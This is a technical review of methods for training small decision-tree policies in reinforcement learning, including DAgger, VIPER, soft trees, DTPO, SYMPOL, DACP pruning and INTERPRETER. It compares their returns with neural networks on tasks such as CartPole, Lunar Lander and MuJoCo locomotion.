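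A classifier that errs once in a thousand cases makes one mistake, on average, in 1,000 separate predictions. A lander policy makes 1,000 decisions in 20 seconds. If it has the same error rate and never recovers from a mistake, it wastes about 368 of those steps on average. In a 100-step episode, it would waste only about five.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight: on some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T. On many other tasks a policy can recover from a mistake. They prove a second bound for a student that disagrees with its teacher at rate ε on the states the student visits. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost once the teacher takes over again, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u equal to 5, the student that errs once in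 a thousand steps would incur an extra cost of at most 5 over 1,000 steps. DAgger therefore has the teacher label the states that the student reaches.

Better analysis has also made plain imitation look more promising. Ross and Bagnell used an example to show that their bound was tight. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), a single demonstration would be enough to copy the teacher perfectly in that example. The example therefore shows how much a given error rate can hurt performance, but not how hard it is to reach a lower one.

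Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth. They train the student to give high probability to the teacher's actions. For a deterministic teacher that follows the same rule at every step, the upper bound on the loss then grows only in proportion to T, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of demonstrations rises. In their test on a simulated two-legged walker, with rewards scaled to make episodes of different lengths comparable, the student's shortfall did not grow with episode length.

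Their main guarantee assumes that the student could represent the teacher's policy. A large network copying another network may come close to meeting this assumption, but a 32-leaf tree copying a network generally won't. The geometric and drift arguments then reinforce each other. If the tree cannot represent the teacher's policy, some disagreement will remain however many demonstrations it learns from, and over a long episode even a small disagreement can make performance much worse.

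When actions are real-valued, the rate of disagreement with the teacher is a poor measure of error. A leaf that outputs 0.6 when the teacher outputs 0.61 counts as a disagreement, so ε is close to 1 for almost any tree and the quadratic bound becomes useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measure the size of the errors instead and find that the worst case is more severe than quadratic. They construct tasks in which the teacher is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially fast whether or not the teacher is in control. The error of a smooth, deterministic student can still exceed its error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

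The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the student is in. Each teacher keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a student that imitates well risks copying the wrong teacher and destabilising its system. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it would imitate the teacher poorly.

This result doesn't count against trees in particular. Simchowitz and colleagues show that policies outside the smooth, simple class can escape it, and a tree with fixed actions isn't smooth because its output jumps at the edge of each leaf. A student can also avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time, or by learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that when the system itself may be unstable, no student of any kind that learns from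 recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. A walking body that falls over without constant correction seems closer to that case.

Training a model to copy decisions creates a risk of drift, for networks as much as for trees. A tree trained directly on reward instead learns from the states its own actions lead to.

### When the closer copy lands worse

If some errors matter more than others, the student that agrees with its teacher more often may still earn a lower return. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report a clear case on the version of the lander with four engine commands: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each command and picks the highest. The researchers recorded the states it visited and the commands it chose, then trained two students on that record.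 The students were a decision tree and a logistic regression, which here computes one weighted sum of the eight state variables for each command and picks the command with the largest sum.

| Student of the DQN teacher | Agreement with teacher | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree agreed with the teacher more often than the other student did, but earned less than a quarter of that student's return. Agreement counts every state equally, but a wrong command high above the pad may do no harm, while the same mistake just before touchdown causes a crash. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary.

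The quadratic bound would not have helped predict this. At 22% disagreement, T²ε exceeds T in any episode longer than four steps, so the bound doesn't rule out the tree losing everything. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5% over a 1,000-step episode would require a disagreement rate of at most one in 20,000.

The size of the tree does not explain its low return either. Qian and colleagues evaluated the full trees and cut them to three levels only for printing. The logistic regression has just 36 numbers: eight weights and a constant for each of the four commands. Its boundaries between commands are slanted, which may suit this task better than the tree's axis-aligned boxes.

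The figure of 198.4% probably reflects a weak teacher more than a strong student. The best network that Paleja and colleagues trained on the continuous version of the lander averaged 298.5. If the ceiling here is also about 300, a teacher with little more than half the student's return averaged roughly 150 or less, below the 200 that counts as a solution. Some of the student's disagreements with such a teacher may have been improvements. When Qian and colleagues used a teacher trained by another algorithm, PPO, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the return and the tree kept 81.8%. On two Atari games, their trees kept nearly all of the return of their DQN and PPO teachers, so the large loss on the lander is not typical of their trees.

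### Mazes with an optimal readable policy

A poor copy can't show whether a good readable policy exists. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, settle that question for one family of tasks. Their maze is a grid in d dimensions with k box-shaped obstacles and a goal. Each move changes one coordinate by one and costs 1. They prove that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of an oblique tree with depth

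O(log k + 2^d).

O(…) means the depth is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. In two or three dimensions, 2^d is only 4 or 8, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of obstacles, and doubling that number adds a few tests.

To build the tree in two dimensions, the proof extends every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and draws two more lines through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, and an agent can move freely within any cell that isn't part of an obstacle. Mansour and colleagues show that there is always a shortest path that goes first to a corner of the current cell and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. There are finitely many corners, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the distance from each one to the goal.

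The tree first locates the agent's cell by repeatedly halving the list of lines in each direction, which takes about log k tests. It then compares the cell's corners by the distance from the agent to the corner plus the distance from the corner to the goal. Within one cell these sums are linear in the agent's position, so an oblique test can compare two of them. A cell in d dimensions has up to 2^d corners, and the tree eliminates them one at a time, which gives the second term in the depth.

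For these mazes, requiring the model to be a tree does not reduce performance. The result also holds under one kind of noise, in which every move has the same fixed chance of leaving the agent where it was. It is a counterexample to the idea that a task requires a black box just because it involves sequential decisions.

It is less certain that a person could read the tree. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth, the number of tests needed to reach a decision. With ten obstacles in two dimensions, there can be 21 lines in each direction, which form 484 cells, and their construction gives each cell at least one leaf. A person could follow a single decision in about a dozen tests, but the whole tree would have far more than 32 leaves. Lipton drew this distinction between following one path and reading the entire model.

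The 2^d term becomes a problem as the number of dimensions d grows, and is already 1,024 at d = 10. The theorem gives only an upper limit, though, so shallower optimal trees may exist. Mansour and colleagues leave open when they do, but prove a tighter limit, O(log k + 2^n), for starting states with at most n non-zero coordinates.

The theorem also concerns only whether such a tree exists when the maze is fully known. The algorithm computes the tree from the position of every obstacle, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover how its actions affect the world. Mansour and colleagues suggest that warehouse robots, factory assembly and even drug dosing can resemble mazes, with a maximum dose acting as an obstacle. The resemblance is weaker for a walking robot. An agent in a maze moves one square and stops, but a torque at a robot's knee changes its speed, and the robot keeps moving after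 the torque ends. Its feet also hit the ground and slip. The proof doesn't account for any of this, and Mansour and colleagues list extending the result beyond mazes as an open problem.

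## How are small decision trees trained to control, and how well do they do on simple tasks?

The maze proof builds its tree from a complete map. A program that learns by trial and error has no map and must find a good policy from the rewards it collects. Neural networks are usually trained to do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all of a model's parameters slightly in the direction that improves the result.

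One common form is the *policy gradient*. The program runs the current policy and estimates the *advantage* Âₜ of each action, meaning how much better that action turned out than the policy's average in the same state. It then moves the parameters in the direction

Σ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. The symbol ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to every parameter, so the method works only if those derivatives are informative.

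Gradient descent has trouble training a decision tree because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the action unchanged. The four-leaf lander tree fires the main engine when the vertical velocity is below −0.30. In the state traced earlier, the velocity was −0.45, so moving the threshold to −0.29 or −0.31 would change nothing, and the derivative of the action with respect to the threshold is zero. At a velocity of exactly −0.30, the action jumps from no thrust to 80% throttle, so the derivative doesn't exist. Gradient descent also can't easily choose which variable to test, since there is nothing halfway between a test of tilt and a test of spin. It can adjust the actions in the leaves, but only after another method has chosen the tests.

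CART and similar algorithms choose a tree's tests without gradients, but they need a fixed set of examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action for each state, and the states the policy visits change as it improves. One solution is to get the answers from a network that has already learned the task.

### Copying a trained network

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, works in rounds:

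1. The teacher network controls the system for some episodes, while the program records each state and the teacher's action.
2. A standard algorithm such as CART fits a student tree to these records.
3. The student controls the system, and the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the new records to all the old ones and fits a new student.
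5. After many repetitions of steps 3 and 4, the program keeps the student that does best in a final check.

If an early tree tips the lander further than the teacher ever did, the next tree learns what the teacher would do in that position.

Ross and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a good student under certain conditions. With u and T as in the earlier bound, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the students satisfies

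J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1),

where ε is the error rate of the best policy the student could have been, measured on the states from all the rounds.

For a small tree, ε may be large. If no 32-leaf tree agrees with the teacher on more than 90% of those states, ε is at least 0.1, and with u equal to 5 the bound allows an extra cost of 500 over 1,000 steps, however many rounds the program runs. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which roughly means that the fitting problem has a single best solution and no others that only look best locally. Growing a tree one split at a time doesn't satisfy that assumption, so the bound is a rough guide for trees but isn't guaranteed to hold.

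Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER in 2018 as a version of DAgger that takes into account how much each mistake costs. Its teacher is usually a deep Q-network (DQN), whose estimate of the future reward of action a in state s is written Q(s, a). VIPER weights each state by

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the best and worst actions available there. Suppose the teacher's estimates for a lander high above the pad run from 245 to 250, and just before touchdown from 50 to 250. The second state then counts 40 times as much as the first when the algorithm fits the tree. This should help with the problem that Qian and colleagues found on the lander, where the student that agreed more often with its teacher earned less.

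In practice, the weighting has made little difference to small trees. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared VIPER with a simpler DAgger-style method, using trees of up to 32 leaves. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. VIPER averaged 457 and the simpler method 446. On the lander with on-off engines, the averages were −200 and −197. VIPER did somewhat better on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part arm, averaging −77 against −97.

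VIPER's original results were better than these, but they came from easier conditions. According to Marton and colleagues, the original trees had about 1,000 nodes because they were meant to be verified by computer rather than read by people. The perfect score on CartPole came from an older, 200-step version of the task. VIPER also needs a separate value for each action, so it does not apply when actions are real numbers.

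### Soft trees and what hardening does to them

A *soft tree* replaces each yes-or-no test with a smooth one, so gradient descent can train it. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, use the test

μ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))),

where x is the state, β gives a weight to each state variable, φ is a threshold and α controls how sharp the test is. The output is μ(x) times the result of one branch plus 1 − μ(x) times the result of the other. Every leaf therefore contributes something to every action.

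In the lander's velocity test, with α equal to 10, the branch that fires the engine gets a weight of 0.82 at a velocity of −0.45. If the threshold moves from −0.30 to −0.31, the weight falls to 0.80, and gradient descent needs that small change to adjust the threshold.

Silva and colleagues also compared Q-learning, the method behind DQN, with policy gradients for training soft trees. They analysed a row of four states in which the best policy moves right from the first two and left from the last two, so a tree needs only one threshold, at 2.5. With Q-learning, the update to the threshold was zero at five values, and training could get stuck at any of them, while with a policy gradient it was zero only at about 2.47. They therefore trained their trees with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

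The trained soft tree is hard to read because each test combines all the variables and each action combines all the leaves. Silva and colleagues *harden* the tree to make it readable. They keep only the variable with the largest weight in each test, turn the smooth test into a yes-or-no one, and leave a single action in each leaf.

Each of these changes alters the policy. Marton and colleagues print a soft tree for CartPole whose first test is positive when

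−1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart velocity + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × pole velocity + 0.99 > 0.

If hardening keeps the cart position, the test becomes "cart position below 0.87" and does not depend on the pole. If it keeps the pole angle instead, the threshold becomes −1.05 radians, but an episode ends when the pole leans by about 0.21 radians, so the answer would always be yes. Hardening also removes the blend between branches, which changes the actions. In the lander example, the soft test gives the main engine 65% throttle at a velocity of −0.45, and the hard test gives it 80%. The learning algorithm tuned all the weights to work together in the soft tree and does not retune them after hardening.

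How much performance is lost in hardening varies widely. In the experiments by Silva and colleagues, the best soft tree for CartPole scored 500 and its hardened version 499.5, but on the lander the score fell from 97.9 to −88. When Marton and colleagues repeated the approach, the CartPole score fell from 500 to 128, and the return on a pendulum-balancing task fell from −310 to −1,343. Their trees were deeper, with up to 128 leaves against at most 32 in the earlier experiments, so hardening changed more tests at once. That may explain part of the difference on CartPole.

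Paleja and colleagues later reduced the loss by smoothing the tests differently, though their best small trees have formulas in the leaves.

### Growing a tree only where it pays

The policy can also stay a hard tree throughout training. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single leaf that covers every state. Each leaf stores the estimated future reward of every action, along with the same estimates for the two leaves that each possible split would create. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate roughly how much a split would raise the expected return, giving more weight to states the policy visits often.

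The method splits a leaf only if the estimated gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slightly with every step without a split and resets to its starting value after each split, so the most valuable splits tend to come first.

Roth and colleagues tested their method on RobotNav, in which a simulated robot steers around obstacles to a goal. Their trees averaged about 11 leaves and a return of −18.6. An older method, which splits a leaf whenever that makes the reward estimates more accurate, produced trees with about 98 leaves and a return of −75.7. When they restricted the older method to about 10 leaves, nearly the same size as their own trees, its return fell to about −103.

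The experiment did not include a neural network for comparison, so it does not measure the remaining performance gap. The method also never revises a split, so a poor early test constrains every later leaf.

### DTPO: fitting a new tree in every round

Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO) can revise any part of the tree because it builds a new one from the root each time. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) observe that the policy-gradient objective has useful derivatives with respect to the tree's outputs, but none with respect to its thresholds. They use those derivatives to calculate target action probabilities, then fit a new tree to these targets.

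Training starts with a single leaf that gives all actions equal probability. In each round, the program runs the policy for 10,000 steps and estimates the advantage of every action it took. It then shifts the action probabilities in each recorded state along the gradient to get new targets. Suppose that in one state the tree gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and the program tried "right", which had an advantage of 1. Considering only that state, and using Vos and Verwer's step size of 1, the new target is 0.73 for "right" and 0.27 for "left".

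A standard algorithm fits a regression tree, which predicts numbers, to all these targets. The new tree replaces the old one only if it improves the objective. Every ten rounds, the program tests a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best of these copies.

The batches have to be large because each new tree is built from scratch. If the 10,000 steps include no examples of a situation, the next tree may lose what the previous one had learned about it. DTPO also trains a neural network to estimate how good each state is, which it needs to calculate advantages. This network is not used to control the system after training.

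Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting the trees from both methods to 16 leaves. They also trained two kinds of neural network, DQN (VIPER's teacher) and PPO. Each result is an average over three training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. Thirteen of the tasks are small decision problems, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole or choosing which computer in a network to restart. The other four are classic control tasks. CartPoleSwingup is a harder version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down, and Pendulum requires swinging an arm upright and holding it there. On Acrobot and Pendulum, returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

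| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 ± 121 | 493.75 ± 6 | 306 ± 112 | 492.62 ± 4 |
| Acrobot | −87 ± 5 | −85 ± 1 | −66 ± 2 | −79 ± 1 |
| CartPoleSwingup | 444 ± 18 | 414 ± 52 | 599 ± 104 | 517 ± 171 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 ± 56 | −628 ± 8 | −154 ± 4 | −149 ± 1 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. DTPO and PPO perform equally well on CartPole. The networks outperform the better tree on Acrobot and Pendulum. They also appear to do better on CartPoleSwingup, but their results vary too much across three runs to say by how much.

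Vos and Verwer report that one of the tree methods beat both networks on four of the 17 tasks. Going by the averages, the four are CartPole, the middle-sized of three frozen-lake maps, one of the computer-network tasks, and Xor. Each lead is within about one standard error, so these results are better read as ties. They still matter, because they mean a 16-leaf tree performs as well as a network on those tasks.

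Results on the 13 other small decision problems are also encouraging. The better tree for each task scored within about 7% of the better network on all of them except tic-tac-toe, where the tree scored 0.86 and the network 0.98. But neither tree method was reliable by itself. On a three-dimensional navigation task, VIPER scored zero because its DQN teacher scored zero, while DTPO scored 49 and PPO 53. On the largest frozen lake, VIPER scored 0.62 and DTPO only 0.15.

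All of these tasks have discrete actions. Vos and Verwer replaced Pendulum's adjustable torque with two choices, full torque in either direction. This makes control easier for a small tree because it doesn't have to approximate a range of torques.

### SYMPOL: gradients through hard splits

Marton and colleagues trained a hard tree directly with gradient descent. Their method, SYMPOL, stores a score and a threshold for each variable at each test. When the tree chooses an action, it uses only the variable with the highest score at each test and rounds the result of the smooth test to 0 or 1. An ordinary axis-aligned tree therefore controls the system throughout training.

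SYMPOL ignores the rounding when it calculates derivatives and uses the slope of the underlying smooth test instead. Researchers call this a *straight-through* estimate. It differs from the true derivative, which is zero almost everywhere, but it often points in a useful direction. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton's doctoral thesis, warns that the estimate can be uninformative about which variable to test. At best, it indicates whether the current variable is suitable.

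Training a tree is also less stable than training a network, because a change to the first test can send many states to different leaves. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience before each update as training goes on, ending with 128 times as much as at the start. Like DTPO, it uses a neural network to estimate the value of states. Marton's thesis reports that separating this network from the tree improved performance more than any other design choice tested. So a tree trained without a teacher can still depend on a black box during training, though not when it is deployed.

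Unlike DTPO as tested, SYMPOL handles real-valued actions. Each leaf holds an average action, and during training the program tries values around it.

The next table gives Marton and colleagues' results, averaged over five training runs with five test episodes each. SYMPOL's trees could have up to 128 leaves, but they averaged about 26 after redundant tests were removed. The Acrobot trees were larger, at about 40 leaves. The distilled trees in the fifth column are the fairest comparison because they averaged about 31 leaves. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill.

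| Task | Actions | Network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree, up to 32 leaves | Distilled tree, up to 256 leaves | Hardened soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | discrete | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | discrete | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 |
| Lunar Lander | discrete | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 |
| Mountain Car | continuous | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | continuous | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 |

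Whether actions are continuous or discrete does not determine how well small trees perform. Mountain Car has continuous actions, but small trees match the network because the underlying rule is simply to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. The lander has only four commands, and every tree in the table does badly on it.

### How much of the gap was due to training?

SYMPOL closed the whole gap between the small distilled tree and the network on CartPole, about 68% of it on Acrobot, 88% on Pendulum and 32% on the lander. Mountain Car had no gap. Better training therefore removed most of the gap on three of the four tasks that had one. These percentages depend on how good the distilled trees were, and even weaker trees would have made SYMPOL look better.

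Distilled trees' scores vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the trees' form. On CartPole, Silva and colleagues fitted an ordinary tree to recorded states and actions from their best model, and it averaged 66, while Marton and colleagues' small distilled tree averaged 446. Vos and Verwer found that four leaves are enough for a nearly perfect score, so the score of 66 does not show that trees cannot balance a pole.

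The choice of teacher affects a distilled tree even when the teacher's own return barely changes. Marton and colleagues repeated their experiments with A2C, an older and less stable policy-gradient algorithm than PPO. On Pendulum, the network's return was −202 with A2C and −191 with PPO, but the return of the larger tree distilled from it fell from −854 with PPO to −1,526 with A2C. They suspect that the A2C network's policy was harder to copy, but they did not test this. SYMPOL's return also fell, but by much less, from −323 to −502.

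Training a tree directly on reward doesn't always produce a better tree than copying a network. In Vos and Verwer's version of Pendulum, DTPO's 16-leaf trees, trained on reward, averaged a return of −628, while VIPER's trees of the same size, trained to copy a network, averaged −207. Since 16-leaf trees can do better than DTPO's did, a low return can come from the training method even when the tree doesn't copy a network.

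The lander results are the hardest to interpret. SYMPOL's trees had about 28 leaves and scored 298 points below the network. But on the continuous version, Paleja and colleagues' 32-leaf tree trained with DAgger averaged 184.7, and Ringer and Tokic's pruned 32-leaf tree averaged 206.4. The continuous version may be easier for a tree because it allows partial throttle and lets the policy fire the main engine and a side booster together. Still, the craft and goal are the same, so it seems likely that much of SYMPOL's shortfall comes from training and that a better small tree exists.

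Tree size seems to matter on CartPoleSwingup. Vos and Verwer trained trees of different sizes and compared the best of six runs for each. They put the number of leaves a nearly optimal policy needs at 64 in the text and at least 128 in a graph caption, both well above 32. Across the tasks in this test, DTPO and VIPER performed about equally at 128 leaves and differed more with smaller trees, but on CartPoleSwingup DTPO did better at 16, 32, 64 and 128 leaves. The two algorithms are quite different, and neither found a nearly optimal tree with 32 leaves, though one may still exist.

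## How far behind are decision trees on simulated walking and running?

Small trees did well on CartPole and Mountain Car, which each have a single motor. A simulated animal or walking robot has several motors that its policy must coordinate. Experiments on these bodies provide the clearest evidence that decision trees perform worse than black-box policies.

### What the bodies have to do

Most of the experiments use MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the body's parts and sets a torque at each joint. *Hyper* (2024) describes the aim as moving forward as fast as possible for 1,000 steps.

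| Body | Form | State variables | Torques | Does a fall end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | three links in a fluid | 8 | 2 | it cannot fall |
| Hopper | one leg | 11 | 3 | yes |
| Walker2d | two legs | 17 | 6 | yes |
| HalfCheetah | flat, cheetah-like runner | 17 | 6 | no |

Most of the reward comes from forward speed. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) gives the formula for an older version of Hopper, in which each step earns

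v − 0.005‖a‖² + 1.

Here v is the forward speed, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques, and the 1 is a bonus for staying up. The episode ends if the body drops below a height of 0.7. A hopper that moves at a speed of 2 with gentle torques earns about 3 points per step, or 3,000 in a full episode. If it falls at step 300, it earns about 900.

HalfCheetah has as many state variables and torques as Walker2d, but mistakes do less harm in it. The task descriptions in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) mention balance for Hopper and Walker2d but not for HalfCheetah. In Gymnasium, a HalfCheetah episode always runs its full length, so a clumsy stride slows the runner but doesn't stop it. A clumsy step in Walker2d can end the episode and lose all the remaining reward. Walker2d therefore has a much larger u, the reward lost through a single wrong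 action, in the bound that Ross and colleagues proved for copied policies.

### Trees with up to 1,024 leaves

In a preprint still under revision, Ringer and Tokic copied the behavior of trained neural networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Three of their ten tasks involved controlling simulated bodies in MuJoCo.

| Body | Network | Tree | Tree's share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
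| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 46% |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 | 100% |

The tree matched the network on Swimmer, which has only two joints and doesn't need to balance. If a good policy used only the maximum torque in either direction at each joint, it would have just four combinations to choose from.

On HalfCheetah, the gap of 3,875 points is more than ten times the spread of the tree's returns, so luck in the test episodes can't explain it. The Walker2d tree was much less consistent, with a spread of 58% of its average return, compared with 7% for the HalfCheetah tree. The walker may have completed some episodes and fallen early in others, but we can't confirm this from the average and spread alone.

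The 46% figure probably overstates how well the Walker2d tree walks. Walker2d also gives a bonus of 1 point per step for staying up, so a policy that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000. If the tree and the network both stayed up throughout, the tree earned about 815 points by walking, or 28% of the network's roughly 2,917.

These trees are also far too big to read, with up to 1,023 tests. Ringer and Tokic write that trees copied from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably. So on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the network beat a model that was also unreadable, and a tree small enough to read would probably have done worse.

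Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the gap, and that a larger tree might do better on Walker2d. The earlier example of a policy with six actions, each copying a different state variable, suggests that error would fall slowly as leaves are added. In that example, with actions between −1 and 1, the worst error of a tree with N leaves is at least N^(−1/6), which is 0.56 for 32 leaves and 0.31 for 1,024. A running body visits only a small part of its state space, so the real errors should be smaller, but they may well also fall slowly.

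An unpruned tree can have more leaves than the task needs, though. Ringer and Tokic note that their CartPole tree kept growing when they allowed it to, although a much smaller one would have been enough.

### Cutting a large tree down

They therefore tried to shrink the trees after training. Their most successful method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), assumes that nodes the policy rarely visits matter less.

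The program runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return has dropped too far, the program puts the batch back, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately, until it has found the nodes it must keep. It also merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action. When it runs out of candidates, it tries again to remove the nodes it put back, and it stops when it can't remove any of them.

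A smaller tree is acceptable if its return is at least

min( max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ ),

where R is the previous tree's return, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one round, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original tree's return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scored 236, Δ is 12 and the floor is 190. After a tree that scored 230, the next one must score at least 218. After a tree that scored 195, it must reach the floor of 190. After a lucky 250, it needs only 224, because Γ caps the requirement.

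The pseudocode in the preprint's appendix instead takes the lower of R − Δ and the floor, which would let the return gradually fall below the floor. It isn't clear which version produced the results.

Ringer and Tokic plot the pruned trees' returns for every task but print the numbers only for the continuous lander. These are some of the steps:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
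|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree scored 43 points more than the 126-leaf tree it was pruned from. Pruning may have removed branches that had overfitted to the teacher's data, which is how Ringer and Tokic explain similar rises elsewhere. The rise may also be due to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations over episodes and each tree had ten test episodes, the standard error of the difference would be about 55 points, larger than the difference itself. With 100 episodes it would be about 18, and the rise would look real. Even then, choosing the best-scoring tree from many pruning steps tends to favor trees whose test scores were high partly by luck.

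The lander results show that a tree can lose most of its leaves and remain a fairly good controller, but not that 32 leaves is better than 126. They also provide little evidence about walking. On most tasks, the plotted returns fall gradually as the tree shrinks, then sharply beyond some point.

Pruning by visits is also particularly risky for bodies that can fall. The branches a walker uses to recover from a stumble may be among the least visited in the tree, so DACP will try to remove them early. Ringer and Tokic added the check on the return because they recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but it protects these branches only if the walker stumbles during the test episodes.

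### INTERPRETER: smaller trees that can run but not walk

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better result on HalfCheetah with far smaller trees. Its method, INTERPRETER, copies a network into an oblique tree and prints the tree as a short Python program. Each test compares one state variable, or the difference between two, with a threshold. HalfCheetah's 17 state variables have 136 such differences, so each test can use any of 153 quantities.

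INTERPRETER trains its trees with DAgger in ten rounds of 10,000 steps each. The trees are small. They have at most 64 nodes, counting both tests and leaves, and therefore at most 32 leaves.

At that size, the trees matched their teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. The number of variables can't explain this, because Walker2d has the same number of state variables and torques as HalfCheetah, and Hopper has fewer. Walker2d and Hopper are the two bodies that can fall, which suggests that small trees are poor at maintaining balance. With only four bodies, however, the pattern could be a coincidence.

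Kohler and colleagues conclude that some of the teachers are too complex for these programs to match. But one of their experiments, on the Atari game *Tennis*, suggests that the training method could also be responsible. Single trees with up to 64 nodes couldn't match the teacher. They then trained two 32-node trees, one for when the player is above the net and one for below, and joined them with a single test on the players' positions. The joined policy beat the 64-node tree.

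The joined policy is an oblique tree with about the same number of leaves as the tree it beat, so the usual procedure had failed to find a better tree of that size. Nobody has tried the same approach on Walker2d, where one tree might handle steady walking and another might handle recovery from a stumble.

### Why the two studies disagree about HalfCheetah

It is strange that a 32-leaf tree matched its teacher on a task where a 1,024-leaf tree reached only 56%. Differences between the teachers probably don't explain this, because both studies used networks trained with the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm and distributed with the same software library. However, the studies ran them on slightly different versions of the simulator.

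The tests are a more likely cause. Ringer and Tokic say they used INTERPRETER's distillation method, but they don't mention testing differences between variables. If their trees were axis-aligned, they could have needed many of the extra leaves to approximate slanted boundaries.

The training data may also have differed. Ringer and Tokic describe using a teacher to generate a large set of states and actions, then fitting a tree to them. They don't mention the later rounds of DAgger, in which the student takes control. In the 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues, DAgger produced clearly better students than plain imitation on MuJoCo tasks.

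Ringer and Tokic also say they fitted a *classifier*, an algorithm that predicts categories. A classifier treats its categories as unrelated, so if the teacher gave a torque of 0.60, predicting 0.61 counts as just as wrong as predicting −1. This works for the lander's four engine commands but suits real-valued torques badly. They don't explain in the preprint how they turned the torques into categories, so it is hard to know how much this mattered.

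Finally, the studies report their results differently. INTERPRETER's returns appear only in graphs, as a share of the teacher's return. A result of 56% would not look like a match on that scale, so the scale alone can't explain the disagreement. But without the original returns, readers can't check how well the teacher ran, and matching a teacher that scored 5,000 would be much less impressive than matching one that scored 8,898.

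An experiment could separate these causes by training trees with both kinds of test on both kinds of data, using one teacher. Until someone does that, 56% is best read as the result of one distillation procedure on HalfCheetah. The evidence that trees lag is stronger on Walker2d, because they fell well short of the network in both studies even though the trees differed in size and probably in training.

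### Solving a task and matching a network

Ringer and Tokic's decision tree loses almost half the network's performance on HalfCheetah, with a return of 5,023 compared with 8,898. It would still count as solving the task in Kohler and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, which sets the threshold at 3,000. That is only about a third of the network's return, so a policy could pass while running at roughly a third of the network's speed.

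The threshold for Hopper, like the one for Walker2d, is partly a matter of choice. The default was 3,800, but the benchmark uses 2,000. Its researchers point out that one publicly available network scores only 2,200.

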